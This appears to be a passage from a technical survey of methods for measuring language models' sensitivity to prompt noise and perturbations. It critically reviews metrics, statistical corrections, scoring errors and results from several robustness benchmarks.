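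$$\psi = \operatorname*{mean}_{i \neq j} \; \frac{\left| \log P(y_j \mid x_i) - \log P(y_j \mid x_j) \right|}{L_j}$$

Here $L_j$ is the number of tokens in response $y_j$, and dividing by it stops long responses from dominating. Suppose the seed prompt and its variant both produce the one-token answer "31", with probability 0.8 for the seed and 0.5 for the variant. Each of the two comparisons contributes |log 0.5 − log 0.8|, or 0.47, and the index is 0.47. A tester who saw only the two outputs would notice no difference. A model that gave the wrong answer, 36, to both prompts with equal probability would get a perfect score of zero, because the index doesn't measure correctness.

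Chatterjee and colleagues tested eight open models with 20 misspelled versions, 20 layouts and 20 paraphrases of each prompt. On multiple-choice questions, layout changes had the largest effect, with values of 0.81 to 1.67, compared with 0.07 to 0.53 for spelling errors. On open-ended requests, paraphrases usually had the largest effect. Instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow requests, were not reliably steadier than their base models. Adding one solved example to the prompt reduced these effects in most cases. It cut the layout value from 1.22 to 0.20 for the base version of Mistral 7B, but only from 1.46 to 1.39 for the instruction-tuned version.

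Calculating $\psi$ requires the probability of a chosen response under a prompt that didn't produce it. Commercial interfaces often return only text, or probabilities for a few likely tokens, so POSIX is mainly a tool for open models and doesn't suit black-box probing. It also takes a lot of computation, since 21 versions of a prompt require 420 cross-comparisons for a single question. Rounding also affects POSIX. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) examines how rounding shifts token probabilities, so a small POSIX value needs a comparison with repeated runs of an unchanged prompt.

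### Running many tests at once

A sweep with ten perturbations at ten levels of severity produces 100 comparisons. Even if no perturbation has any effect, about five comparisons will look significant at the 5% level. If the tests are also independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. A report that mentions only the five significant results would look convincing, even though they arose by chance.

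The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 100 tests, a result counts only if its p-value is below 0.0005, and the chance of any false alarm across all 100 stays below 5%. Detecting a drop from 80% to 70% at this stricter level takes about 690 runs of each prompt instead of 290. Testers can reduce the number of runs needed by choosing a few comparisons in advance.

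Rauba and colleagues recommend this correction, and their own role experiment shows why it matters. They tested eight roles on each of nine models and marked 18 of the 72 results as significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce three or four, so the models probably did react to some of the roles. But a Bonferroni correction for 72 tests would set the threshold at about 0.0007, and only two results, both for the comedian role, have p-values low enough that they might pass. The other 16 are better evidence that roles affect answers in general than that a particular role affects a particular model. The problem is worse for a search program that tries thousands of prompts and keeps the failures.

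### Errors in scoring

More runs reduce the effect of chance, but they don't correct a scorer that makes mistakes. Let $a$ be the model's true accuracy, $f$ the share of correct answers that the scorer rejects, and $g$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then:

$$\text{measured accuracy} = a(1-f) + (1-a)\,g$$

If $f$ and $g$ are the same for the seed prompt and its variants, scoring errors make real effects look smaller. With $f$ at 5% and $g$ at 10%, a true drop of 30 points is measured as 25.5. It is more dangerous if $f$ changes with the perturbation. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time on both versions of the pencil question, but the list layout leads it to write "31 (36 − 5)". A scorer that takes the last number in the output reads this as 5. If such replies raise $f$ from 2% to 12%, measured accuracy falls by 8 points although the model's arithmetic is as good as before.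 Running each prompt thousands of times would make this false drop more statistically significant without correcting it.

Wrong answer keys can hide a real drop in accuracy or create a false one. If the key for the night-train question wrongly gives 02:15, a model that reliably answers 01:15 is marked wrong both before and after the perturbation, so the test can't detect any harm the perturbation does. If an edit changes the correct answer and the validity check misses it, a model that answers the edited question correctly is marked wrong, and its measured accuracy drops when it shouldn't.

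Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that scoring explains much of the sensitivity that earlier researchers reported. They tested seven models on questions from six benchmarks, using 12 templates that varied the instructions, option labels and requested answer format. They then compared the usual scoring rules with scoring by Gemini 2.0 Flash, which read each output alongside the correct answer.

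The usual rule for scoring multiple-choice questions is to take the answer option to which the model gives the highest probability, without looking at the text it writes. One template asked for a reply in the form "I have chosen option [choice]", so the model's most likely next word was presumably "I", and the probabilities of the options at that point may have had little to do with its eventual choice. Under this rule, Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judging model, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the judged scores, but 12 scores with that standard deviation can't be more than about 2.5 points apart, so this is probably a misprint.) For Llama 2, an older model, the standard deviation fell from 14 points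 to 1.8, so the difference isn't just due to newer models being steadier.

Templates also agreed more on how the models ranked when a model judged the answers. Hua and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if every template puts the models in the same order. For the four open models, it rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge, but only from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The paper's headline figure for GPQA is 0.90, but that includes three commercial models that the old rule could not score, so it isn't comparable with the 0.15. On MATH, where the customary rule recognizes equivalent mathematical expressions, the rule and the judge gave almost the same correlation, 0.96, which suggests that a well-written rule can be as good as a judging model.

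Models used as judges also need to be checked. Three students marked 600 answers from each benchmark, and their majority verdicts agreed closely with the judge's, with an overall kappa of 0.92 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1). Kappa fell to 0.67 on questions about long stories, but the students agreed with one another only slightly more on those. The choice of judge barely affected the results for six of the seven models. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose scores had a standard deviation of 0.5 points when GPT-4o-mini was the judge and 2.0 points when Gemini judged its own answers. Testers can check for this kind of problem by having people mark a sample of both passes and failures for each perturbation, without telling them which version of the prompt produced each answer.

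The students' marks also weaken the paper's conclusion that templates have minimal impact on correctness. The model's answers were either all correct or all wrong across the 12 templates for only 73% of questions, and for only 52% on GPQA. Average accuracy can stay level while individual answers change, because a template can correct some answers and make others wrong. Chance may account for some of the other 27%, since Hua and colleagues ran each template once at temperature zero and report no reruns. If every question were equally unstable, chance could explain all of it only if two identical runs disagreed about 5% of the time, which is slightly more than the highest rate that Faghih and colleagues found.

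The later study, by Faghih and colleagues, suggests that models remain quite sensitive to wording even with better scoring. It used judging models for open-ended questions and a program that recognizes equivalent expressions for mathematics. It also reworded the questions, while Hua and colleagues mostly changed the text around them. For the typical model, correctness depended on the wording for 55% of questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and for 20% to 24% in two sets of maths problems. These shares have the same weakness as worst-case scores, because a question counts if just one of its seven to ten wordings gives an odd result. The comparison with repeated sampling is more reliable. On TruthfulQA, two answers from Qwen3 8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when it was different. Subtracting the first figure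 from the second, a simple form of variance decomposition, leaves about 11 percentage points that sampling can't explain.

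## Measuring how performance responds as noise increases

A tester raises the severity of the damage to a seed prompt in steps and measures accuracy at each step. Comparing the seed prompt with only one damaged version would show whether that amount of damage matters, but not whether half as much would do the same harm.

The tester first sets the noise levels, such as 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of words altered. At each level, a program draws fresh noise several times, and the target model answers the same questions each time, because harder questions at one level could look like an effect of noise. The average accuracy at each level gives the response curve. The tester then applies a statistical test to the curve and draws a conclusion using a rule chosen before the runs began.

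Whether that rule applies depends on what the noise removes. Typing errors usually leave the answer recoverable, so a flat curve is a good sign. If the noise removes information that the answer depends on, accuracy should fall. A model that still answers 31 to the pencil question with every number blanked out has probably memorized the question.

### Noise-response calibration

Khomiakov and Frellsen's method, presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, is for people who want a language model to label data or grade outputs but have few trusted labels to check it against. The user adds increasing noise to the inputs and accepts the model for the task only if its performance gets significantly worse.

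Most of their tests used tables from the UCI repository, a public collection of datasets for machine learning. The model saw 20 rows with their correct labels and then predicted the labels of other rows. A program added random numbers from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution to the numeric columns and left any other columns alone. The signal-to-noise ratio, measured in decibels, set the amount:

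$$\text{SNR}_{\text{dB}} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{column}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{column}}$ is the variance of the clean values in a column and $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$ is the variance of the added numbers. Suppose a table of houses has a column of floor areas with a standard deviation of 50 square metres. At 40 decibels, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 square metres, which hardly matters. At 20 decibels it is 5 square metres, and at 0 decibels it is 50, as large as the variation between houses.

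Khomiakov and Frellsen tested each table with two types of noise. Uncorrelated noise changes each column independently, so it can produce a very large house with one room. Correlated noise follows the relationships between the columns, so a house that gains floor area tends to gain rooms as well. Each column receives the same amount of noise in both versions.

For text, they used four collections of film reviews, business reviews and financial news, and asked the model to label the sentiment. The program applied the word and character corruption described earlier to each word with probability $\alpha\, p_{\max}$, where $\alpha$ is the severity from 0 to 1 and $p_{\max}$ is the highest corruption rate. At high severities this removes many of the words that express the sentiment, so the noise no longer preserves the meaning and a drop in accuracy is reasonable.

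The researchers fitted a straight line to the scores from all five runs at every level:

$$P_{k,r} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 n_k + \varepsilon_{k,r}$$

$P_{k,r}$ is the performance in repetition $r$ at severity level $k$, $n_k$ is the severity, $\beta_0$ is the line's starting height, $\beta_1$ is its slope, and $\varepsilon_{k,r}$ is the leftover error. Dividing the estimated slope by its standard error gives a t-statistic. The test is one-sided, so only a downward slope can be significant. With five levels and five repetitions, the slope is significant at the 5% level if the t-statistic is below about −1.71. Khomiakov and Frellsen call a task sensitive if it passes this test and insensitive if it doesn't.

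A significant downward slope doesn't show that more noise never helps. With enough repetitions, accuracies of 0.90, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.60 would produce one, even though accuracy rises between the second and third levels. The result also depends on the horizontal scale. For tables, severity is 40 minus the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, which Khomiakov and Frellsen describe as linear in noise intensity. But decibels are logarithmic. In the house example, lowering the ratio from 40 to 20 adds 4.5 square metres to the standard deviation of the noise, while lowering it from 20 to 0 adds 45. If only the last few levels reduce accuracy, a straight line will fit badly.

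GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell significantly on all four text collections. The estimated slopes ranged from −0.21 for IMDB, which contains film reviews, to −0.42 for SST-2, which contains short extracts from film reviews. A slope of −0.42 is a fitted drop of 42 percentage points between no noise and full severity. IMDB may have fallen least because its reviews are long, and a long review can lose many words and still contain a clear verdict. Khomiakov and Frellsen suggest instead that IMDB fell least because it has only two labels, so guessing scores 50%, compared with 20% for Yelp reviews, which have five possible star ratings. But SST-2 also has two labels, and its slope was the steepest.

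On the tables, by contrast, performance fell significantly on only 49 of 138 classification tasks (36%) and 5 of 21 regression tasks (24%), where the model predicts a number instead of a label.

### What a flat curve can mean

Khomiakov and Frellsen treat a flat curve as a warning that the model may be relying on memorized associations or quirks of the dataset. A flat curve could also have several more ordinary causes.

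Accuracy can stay flat as noise increases because the model was hardly better than guessing to begin with. If 62% of the rows in a table have the same label, a model that always gives that label scores 62% at every noise level. This may have happened on many of the insensitive tasks. In a check on clean data, GPT-5-mini's median accuracy was 61.8% on the insensitive classification tasks, and half of all the classification tables had only two labels. The paper doesn't report how often the most common label occurs in each table, so readers can't tell which models did better than always giving that label.

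The clean-data check, which covered 124 of the datasets, was meant to show that the model does badly on the insensitive tasks. Median accuracy was 69.1% for the sensitive tasks and 61.8% for the insensitive ones, a gap of 7.3 points. Khomiakov and Frellsen bootstrapped this gap, recalculating it on thousands of random resamples of the data, and got a 95% interval of −3.6 to +18.6 points, which includes zero. Even a clear gap would not have favoured their explanation, because a model that was mostly guessing would have both low accuracy and a flat curve without memorizing anything.

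The prompts may have caused some of the flat curves, as Khomiakov and Frellsen themselves mention. To save space, they showed the model at most ten features of each row. If the useful columns were missing from the prompt, adding noise to the others would make little difference. Of the 88 tables with 20 features or fewer, 41 were sensitive, compared with only 8 of the 50 tables with more than 20, including 1 of the 17 with more than 50.

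Chance, on the other hand, inflates the count. A classification task counted as sensitive if accuracy fell significantly under either type of noise. Each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, so even if noise had no effect, between 5% and nearly 10% of the 138 tasks (roughly 7 to 13) would qualify, depending on how closely the two tests agree. The actual total was 49. Of these, 32 were significant under both types of noise, which chance can't plausibly explain. The other 17 were significant under only one type (11 correlated, 6 uncorrelated), and a fair number of those could be false alarms.

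The method is also hard to use where labels are scarce, because calculating accuracy at each noise level requires labelled rows. Anyone who has those can measure the model's clean accuracy directly. Adding noise is useful only when clean accuracy is good, because it can then show whether that accuracy depends on the inputs. If high accuracy doesn't fall even when the noise is as large as the signal, that would be a reason for suspicion, particularly with famous public datasets that a model may have seen in training. A tester could then shuffle each column's values between rows. If accuracy still doesn't fall, it must come from something other than those values.

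Khomiakov and Frellsen call their results preliminary. They ran the main study on one model and note that a straight line can miss nonlinear deterioration.

### A break that a straight line hides

Suppose a tester misspells an increasing share of the words in a set of questions and gets these results:

| Share of words altered | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured accuracy | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
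| Fitted straight line | 0.956 | 0.863 | 0.770 | 0.677 | 0.584 |

The fitted line falls by 9.3 percentage points a step, with a t-statistic of about −3.4 and a one-sided p-value of about 0.02, so the tester could correctly report a significant decline. But accuracy barely changes through a severity of 0.2, then drops 28 points in a single step. At 0.2, the line predicts 77% and the model scores 88%. Two flat segments, at accuracies of 0.89 for the first three levels and 0.59 for the last two, fit far better, with squared errors that sum to 0.0004, compared with 0.022 for the line.

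The collapse point describes this curve more usefully than the slope does. Golsefid defines it as the lowest severity level $k$ at which accuracy falls below 80% of the model's accuracy on unaltered prompts:

$$\text{CP} = \min\{k : \text{acc}(L_k) < 0.80 \times \text{acc}(L_0)\}$$

In the example, the threshold is 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72, so the collapse point is 0.3. The 80% is a convention, but any fraction from 67% to 97% would give the same collapse point here, which is a sign that performance drops sharply.

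The spacing of the noise levels limits how precisely the tester can locate the break. Accuracy crosses 0.72 somewhere between 0.2 and 0.3, so the tester should add levels there, such as 0.225, 0.25 and 0.275. Accuracies of 0.88, 0.87 and 0.61 at these levels would place the break between 0.25 and 0.275. Accuracies of 0.81, 0.74 and 0.67 would mean that accuracy falls steeply across the whole interval rather than suddenly at one point, which the original levels were too far apart to show.

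This second round need not be large. The sample-size formula in the previous section gives about 35 independent answers at each level to detect a drop from 88% to 60%, but about 3,800 to confirm the small drop from 90% to 88%, so it makes sense to use most of the remaining runs around the break. The tester should also rerun 0.2 and 0.3 with fresh noise, because the largest of several gaps is likely to be partly due to chance.

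Short prompts limit how finely severity can be varied. The pencil question has 20 words, so a severity of 0.2 means four altered words and 0.3 means six, with only five in between. Finer levels require longer prompts or a scale that counts altered letters.

An average curve can also decline smoothly when the model's answers to each question change abruptly from reliably right to reliably wrong, if the change happens at a different severity for each question. Plotting a few questions separately, with repeated runs, would show this.

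The type of noise also affects the shape of the curve. *Input Perturbations Propagate Differently* (2026) describes experiments on GPT-2 in which replacing characters made the output deteriorate abruptly, while replacing whole tokens made it deteriorate more smoothly. Shuffling the tokens had a slower, more diffuse effect. The change was probably abrupt for characters because a misspelling can make the tokenizer split a familiar word into several unfamiliar tokens. GPT-2 is small and old, so current models may not show the same curves, but these results are a reason not to assume that performance declines in a straight line for every type of noise.

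Scoring can also create a steep drop. If a maths problem needs ten correct steps and the model gets each step right independently 99% of the time, it solves 90% of such problems. If noise lowers the rate to 95% per step, it solves 60%, and at 90% it solves 35%. Accuracy per step falls gradually, but a scorer that checks only the final answer records a much faster fall.

### Collapse points in a graded stress test

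Golsefid's stress test, published in August 2026, applies the collapse point to grade-school maths. The 100 seed questions come from GSM8K, a public set of word problems, and are the same ones that an earlier benchmark, GSM-Symbolic, used. A language model wrote variants of these questions in seven families at five levels each, and 4,473 of the variants passed the validity checks discussed earlier. Four models answered each variant once and each unaltered question three times.

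Six of the families are edits of the kinds described earlier, which should leave the answer unchanged. The seventh makes the question unanswerable, for example by leaving out how many boxes Mia bought in the pencil question. The model should then say that the question can't be answered.

The table gives the level at which each model collapsed. Level 1 is the mildest, and a dash means accuracy stayed above the threshold at all five levels.

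| | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered questions | 98% | 94% | 89% | 72% |
| Collapse threshold | 78% | 75% | 71% | 58% |
| Paraphrase | – | – | – | – |
| Typing errors and other noise | – | – | – | 2 |
| Formatting | – | – | – | – |
| Irrelevant sentences | – | – | 1 | – |
| Added length | – | – | 3 | – |
| Conflicting instructions | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
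| Unanswerable questions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

The two strongest models handled every ordinary change to the text. Of the two weaker models, Phi-4 mini, a small open model, performed worse with typing errors, and GPT-4o mini performed worse with irrelevant or extra text.

GPT-4o mini's performance collapsed at the mildest level of irrelevant text. The text may have distracted the model, but scoring could also explain part of the drop. The model wrote out its working, and when the scoring program found no answer in the requested format, it took the last number in the output, which may not have been the model's answer. Phi-4 mini also wrote out its working and did not collapse at that level, which makes distraction more likely but doesn't rule out a scoring problem.

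The performance of all four models collapsed under conflicting instructions. For o4-mini and Gemini, this happened only with the strongest commands, and it is debatable whether obeying those is a failure. GPT-4o mini's collapse is more clearly a failure because it happened at level 2, where the text only suggests a wrong operation, such as adding instead of subtracting.

For unanswerable questions, the five levels are types of question, not degrees of severity, so putting them in another order would change the collapse point. The models flagged 92% to 95% of questions with missing information and 78% to 90% of those with fabricated evidence. They did worse on facts that nobody can know yet (36% to 74%) and on invented entities (33% to 67%). On impossible premises, Phi-4 mini flagged 47% and the three commercial models flagged 7% or 8%. The commercial models usually did the arithmetic and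 returned a number, although the prompt told them to explain why an impossible question couldn't be answered.

These last questions also distort the overall response curve. Averaged over all seven families, o4-mini's accuracy falls from 98% with no perturbation to 65% at level 5, and Gemini's falls from 94% to 46%. Golsefid attributes the sharp drop to the impossible premises, which are all at level 5. Accuracy didn't drop sharply on heavier paraphrases or formatting changes, so the curve mostly reflects a change in the type of question. It's better to plot each family separately, because the average makes it look as if the models withstand moderate noise and then fail under heavy noise.

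Golsefid also reports a measure called stability, which gives larger edits more weight:

$$\text{Stability} = \frac{\sum_i \text{correct}_i \times \text{score}_i}{\sum_i \text{score}_i}$$

The score is the share of the character sequence that changed. Suppose a model answers the misspelt pencil question correctly (a score of 0.043) but fails when the prompt includes the sentence about the brother's pens (0.117). Its accuracy on the two variants is 0.5, but its stability is 0.043/0.160, or 0.27. Stability therefore favours models that cope with long additions, whether or not those are the harder edits. On typing errors, stability was 0.47 for Phi-4 mini and 0.99 for o4-mini.

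A relative threshold allows for differences in ability, but it also sets a lower standard for weak models. Phi-4 mini could get 40% of the questions wrong without reaching its collapse point. A collapse point should therefore always be reported with the model's accuracy on unaltered questions.

The collapse points are also less certain than their whole-number values suggest. An average combination of family and level has about 128 variants, so an accuracy near 78% would have a margin of error of about 7 points either way if the variants were independent. Many share a seed question, so the real margin is probably wider. Golsefid gives no confidence intervals for the collapse points. The collapse point is also defined as the first level below the threshold, so each extra level adds to the chance of a false alarm. Suppose a model scores 90% on clean questions and its true accuracy is 80% at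 all five noisy levels. With 50 independent questions per level, its measured accuracy has a 27% chance of falling below the 72% threshold at least once. A stricter rule could require two consecutive levels below the threshold.

The study is a single-author preprint that covers one type of task. GPT-4o mini, one of the four models tested, also graded the answers to the unanswerable questions. The broad pattern is more believable than any particular collapse point until someone compares a sample of the automatic checks and grades with human judgments, as Golsefid recommends.

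### Finding a sharp change without an answer key

All these methods require an answer key. Without one, a tester can still look for a sudden change in what the model writes. Physicists have a similar problem when they look for phase transitions, such as water turning to steam, in systems where they don't know which property to measure. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024) adapts one of the physicists' methods.

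The tester picks a quantity $T$ to vary and a row of evenly spaced values for it. At each point between two neighbouring values, the tester pools the outputs from a few settings on the left and a few on the right, then measures how easy it is to tell the two pools apart. If $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are the probabilities of output $x$ on the left and right, the measure that Arnold and colleagues mainly use works out as:

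$$D = \frac{1}{2} \sum_x \frac{(p(x) - q(x))^2}{p(x) + q(x)}$$

$D$ is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outputs in common. A peak in $D$ marks a place where the model's behavior changes quickly.

The simplest test used the prompt "T is larger than 42. True or False?" with different whole numbers in place of T. For the instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B, $D$ had a clear peak around 42 and was fairly flat elsewhere. A chat-tuned version of Llama 3 also had a peak there. The base versions of both models had none, so their answers did not change noticeably at the point where the statement becomes true. The method can locate a change without anyone marking the answers, but it doesn't show whether the answers on either side are right, because a model that said "True" below 42 and "False" above it would produce the same peak.

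It can also find changes that nobody was looking for. When the prompt was just a number, the behavior of models from the Pythia family changed between the prompts "2020" and "2021". Arnold and colleagues trace this to the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, which encodes numbers just below 2021 as one token and numbers from 2021 as two. An accuracy curve could have missed this change, since a bare number has no correct answer.

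The researchers varied numbers in prompts, the temperature setting and the stage of training, but not typing errors. *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs*, a later paper by Arnold and Lörch, used a similar measure to look for sudden changes as a model is trained on harmful examples. Noise severity can replace $T$ in the same way.

Suppose that, on one question, the model answers 31 with the probabilities in the worked example above and otherwise answers 36. Between adjacent severities, $D$ is below 0.0005 for every pair except 0.2 and 0.3, where it is 0.10. The calculation uses only how often each answer occurs, so the tester would find the break without knowing that 31 is correct.

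Adding levels then helps to distinguish a jump from a steep slope. Arnold and colleagues show that, for a smooth change, $D$ shrinks with the square of the distance between neighbouring levels. If the probability of answering 31 changes smoothly between 0.2 and 0.3 and is 0.74 halfway, adding a level there replaces the $D$ of 0.10 with two values of about 0.03 and 0.02. If the probability jumps instead, $D$ stays at 0.10 across one half of the interval and is almost zero across the other.

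Pooling more settings on each side makes the method less likely to mistake one odd setting for a lasting change. Arnold and colleagues saw this problem when they compared versions of a model saved during training. Some peaks came from a single version whose outputs differed sharply from those of its two neighbours, which they confirmed by comparing the neighbours with each other. The same check works in a noise sweep when accuracy drops at one level and recovers at the next.

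Lack of access to token probabilities is again the main obstacle for outside testers. Arnold and colleagues generated about 10,000 short outputs for each value of the number in the prompt and used token probabilities to calculate how likely each output was at the other values. A tester without these probabilities can count the outputs instead if they are short answers, but small samples make identical distributions look different. With two possible answers and 20 outputs at each setting, $D$ averages about 0.025 even if nothing has changed. With 100 outputs it averages about 0.005, so the break in the example would still be easy to see.

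For longer outputs, Arnold and colleagues suggest training a classifier to tell the left pool from the right. The permutation test from the previous section can also be used to compare neighbouring severity levels instead of a seed prompt and its variant, with a correction for the number of pairs. With this test, the number of outputs needed grows quickly as the schedule becomes finer. By Rauba and colleagues' approximation, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many outputs. They also found that changes were harder to detect in longer prompts, so if a sweep adds text and the test detects no change, the reason may only be that the test has become weaker.

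## What noise sweeps have found

Most published sweeps apply a fixed list of edits to each question and compare the scores, without plotting a full response curve. The most quoted results come from models several generations old, so they don't describe current systems.

### Early results, 2023 and 2024

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) changed only the layout of prompts. Each prompt consists of labelled fields, such as "Passage:" followed by a text and "Answer:" followed by a blank. The paper's grammar, a set of rules for building layouts, can change the capitals in a label, the separator after it, the spacing between fields and the numbering of answer options, but not the wording of the labels.

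Testing every layout on every question would cost too much. Their program, FormatSpread, therefore treats layouts like slot machines with unknown payouts, and looks for the best and the worst with a limited number of tests:

1. For each layout, the program keeps a probability distribution over its true accuracy. The distribution narrows as results arrive.
2. In each round, the program draws one random value from every distribution and chooses the layout with the highest value.
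3. It tests that layout on a small batch of new questions and updates the layout's distribution.
4. After spending half its budget, it starts choosing the lowest value instead, to find the worst layout.

This procedure, called Thompson sampling, runs most tests on promising layouts. It still occasionally tests a layout with few results, because that layout's wide distribution sometimes produces an extreme value.

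The largest accuracy gap between two layouts was 76 percentage points, for LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from 2023. The median gap across models was only 7.5 points, with ten random layouts for each of 53 tasks. GPT-3.5 had a median gap of 6.4 points with 320 layouts. Part of these median gaps could be due to chance, because ten equally good layouts, tested on 1,000 questions each, can differ by about 5 points. Sclar and colleagues also scored most answers by comparing the probabilities of the options, which Hua and colleagues later found can exaggerate layout effects.

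They also compared LLaMA-2-13B with LLaMA-2-70B. When either model beat the other by at least 2 points in one layout, a second layout reversed the result by at least 2 points 14% of the time. In 76% of those reversals, both results were statistically significant. Someone who tested the two models in only one layout could therefore have reached a firm conclusion that another layout would have contradicted.

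Two projects from 2024 changed the numbers in questions instead. Such edits change the correct answer, so the tester recalculates it and checks whether accuracy stays the same. In one, Mirzadeh and colleagues built GSM-Symbolic by turning grade-school problems from GSM8K into templates and filling in new values. The statistical objection is that scores on such sets vary by chance. For a model that is right 90% of the time, the best and worst scores on 20 equally hard sets of 100 questions will differ by about 11 points on average. New values can also make the arithmetic harder. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* that GSM-Symbolic gives no conclusive evidence that strong models break down, because GPT-4o and even Llama 3 8B handle its questions well.

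Nezhurina and colleagues made their own test public in May 2024. It is a short puzzle called "Alice in Wonderland", in which Alice has N brothers and M sisters and the model has to say how many sisters her brother has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. They used no number above 7, which kept the arithmetic trivial, and ran each of four number pairs at least 30 times with each style of instruction. GPT-4's average of 48% hid the fact that it was nearly always right on one pair and nearly always wrong on another.

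Chance can't explain a difference that large. With 60 runs, as in the GPT-4 experiment, a pair with a true success rate of 48% would score within about 13 points of 48% in 95% of experiments. Control questions about the same family, such as how many girls there were in total, ruled out some other explanations. The answer to that question is also M + 1, and models that failed the puzzle mostly got it right whatever the numbers. They could evidently read the numbers and add one, so the difficulty was probably in recognizing that Alice is one of her brother's sisters.

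A more serious objection is that four prompts are a tiny sample, even if sixty runs measure each one precisely. A puzzle that became known because models fail it is also unlikely to be typical. Nezhurina and colleagues themselves call the lack of diversity a key limitation.

Another problem is that models may have trained on a puzzle once it is public. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out a month after the puzzle and solved it almost every time, but did badly on a close variant that was not yet public. When the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original puzzle, it developed the same pattern. Claude may therefore have seen the puzzle in training, though the experiment shows only that such exposure could produce this result.

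### One character between examples

Testers often put a few solved examples before a question to show the model what kind of answer they expect. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, varied the character that separates one example from the next. They tried 30 characters and left everything else unchanged. These are the results on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on school, university and professional subjects:

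| Model | Best score | Worst score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.0% (line break) | 33.7% (&) | 18.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.2% (!) | 64.2% (closing bracket) | 16.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.0% (!) | 41.5% (#) | 23.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.2% (!) | 30.8% (?) | 29.4 |
| GPT-4o | 78.6% (@) | 33.0% (?) | 45.6 |

GPT-4o's gap depends heavily on the question mark, which alone accounts for more than half of the variance in its scores. The model averaged 69.3% over all 30 characters, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so a model that normally gets about 70% may have been answering the question-mark prompts in a form that the scorer didn't accept. The effect also varies between benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, the gap was 5.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.8 for Qwen2.5 7B.

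Su and colleagues added a line telling the model which character separates the examples. This raised the average score in all nine comparisons, which covered three models and three benchmarks, by between 1.5 and 27.9 points. The models had apparently had trouble telling where one example ended and the next began. However, a higher average doesn't guarantee that scores vary less from one character to another.

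### Brittlebench

Romanou and colleagues tested a much wider range of edits on newer models. The version of their paper dated 23 October 2026 covers Claude Opus 4.5, the August 2025 version of GPT-5, and six open models: Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Llama 3.3 70B, and Qwen3 4B, 8B and 32B. The models answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, ARC, TruthfulQA, GPQA, MathQA and LogiQA. Each model put the letter of its chosen option inside an answer tag, which a program then read.

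The 15 edits fall into four groups. Word-level edits add typos or extra spaces, split or merge words, or delete small words such as "of". Padding adds characters at both ends of the text. Augmentation adds a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory restatement. The last group is three kinds of paraphrase. Some of the edits are severe. For example, the typo generator by default gives every word a 50% chance of damage, far above the rate at which ordinary users make typos.

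In the researchers' audit of the four riskiest word-level edits, GPT-5 judged that 99.8% of the variants had kept all the crucial information. The few failures included one where the edit split "greater than" and another where it deleted an "of" that expressed a relation between quantities. Three experts also labelled 35 variants for each combination of edit and benchmark, and GPT-5's labels matched theirs 94% of the time. Because GPT-5 approved almost every variant, nearly all the disagreements must be over variants that it approved and the experts rejected, so the true share of damaged questions may be several per cent. If 6% of the questions became unanswerable and Claude got all of those wrong, its accuracy would fall by nearly 5 points.

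The next table gives the drop from the worst edit in each group, averaged over the six benchmarks. The prompts contained no solved examples.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Six open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered questions | 78.6% | 74.0% | 43.5–81.5% |
| Drop: word-level edits | 6.5 points | 9.3 | 7.1–9.4 |
| Drop: padding | 1.9 | 0.8 | 5.4–21.6 |
| Drop: augmentation | 1.6 | 4.8 | 0.8–14.8 |
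| Drop: paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0–1.2 |

These drops are for the worst edit, so they are larger than a typical edit would cause. Across all six word-level edits, Claude lost an average of 3.2 points and GPT-5 lost 5.5. The figures also depend on the choice of benchmarks. Resampling the six benchmarks gave a 95% interval for the word-level drop of 4.2 to 10.1 points for Claude and 4.1 to 17.2 for GPT-5.

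Ten of the 15 edits, including split words, emotional appeals and all the paraphrases, each lowered GPT-5's score by 3.5 to 5.7 points, while padding barely lowered it. Edits this different seem unlikely to have such similar effects. Some unnoticed difference between batches of runs could produce the same pattern, and the researchers can't rule that out because they ran each prompt only once.

Putting five quotation marks at each end of the text cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 43.5% to 21.9%, the largest drop in the table (21.6 points). The lower score is about what a model would get by guessing among four or five options. With solved examples in the prompt, accuracy after the same edit was 10.7%, well below guessing, so the model must often have returned no answer that the program could read. That is a fault in a system that needs a fixed output format, but it doesn't show that the model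 had lost the ability to answer.

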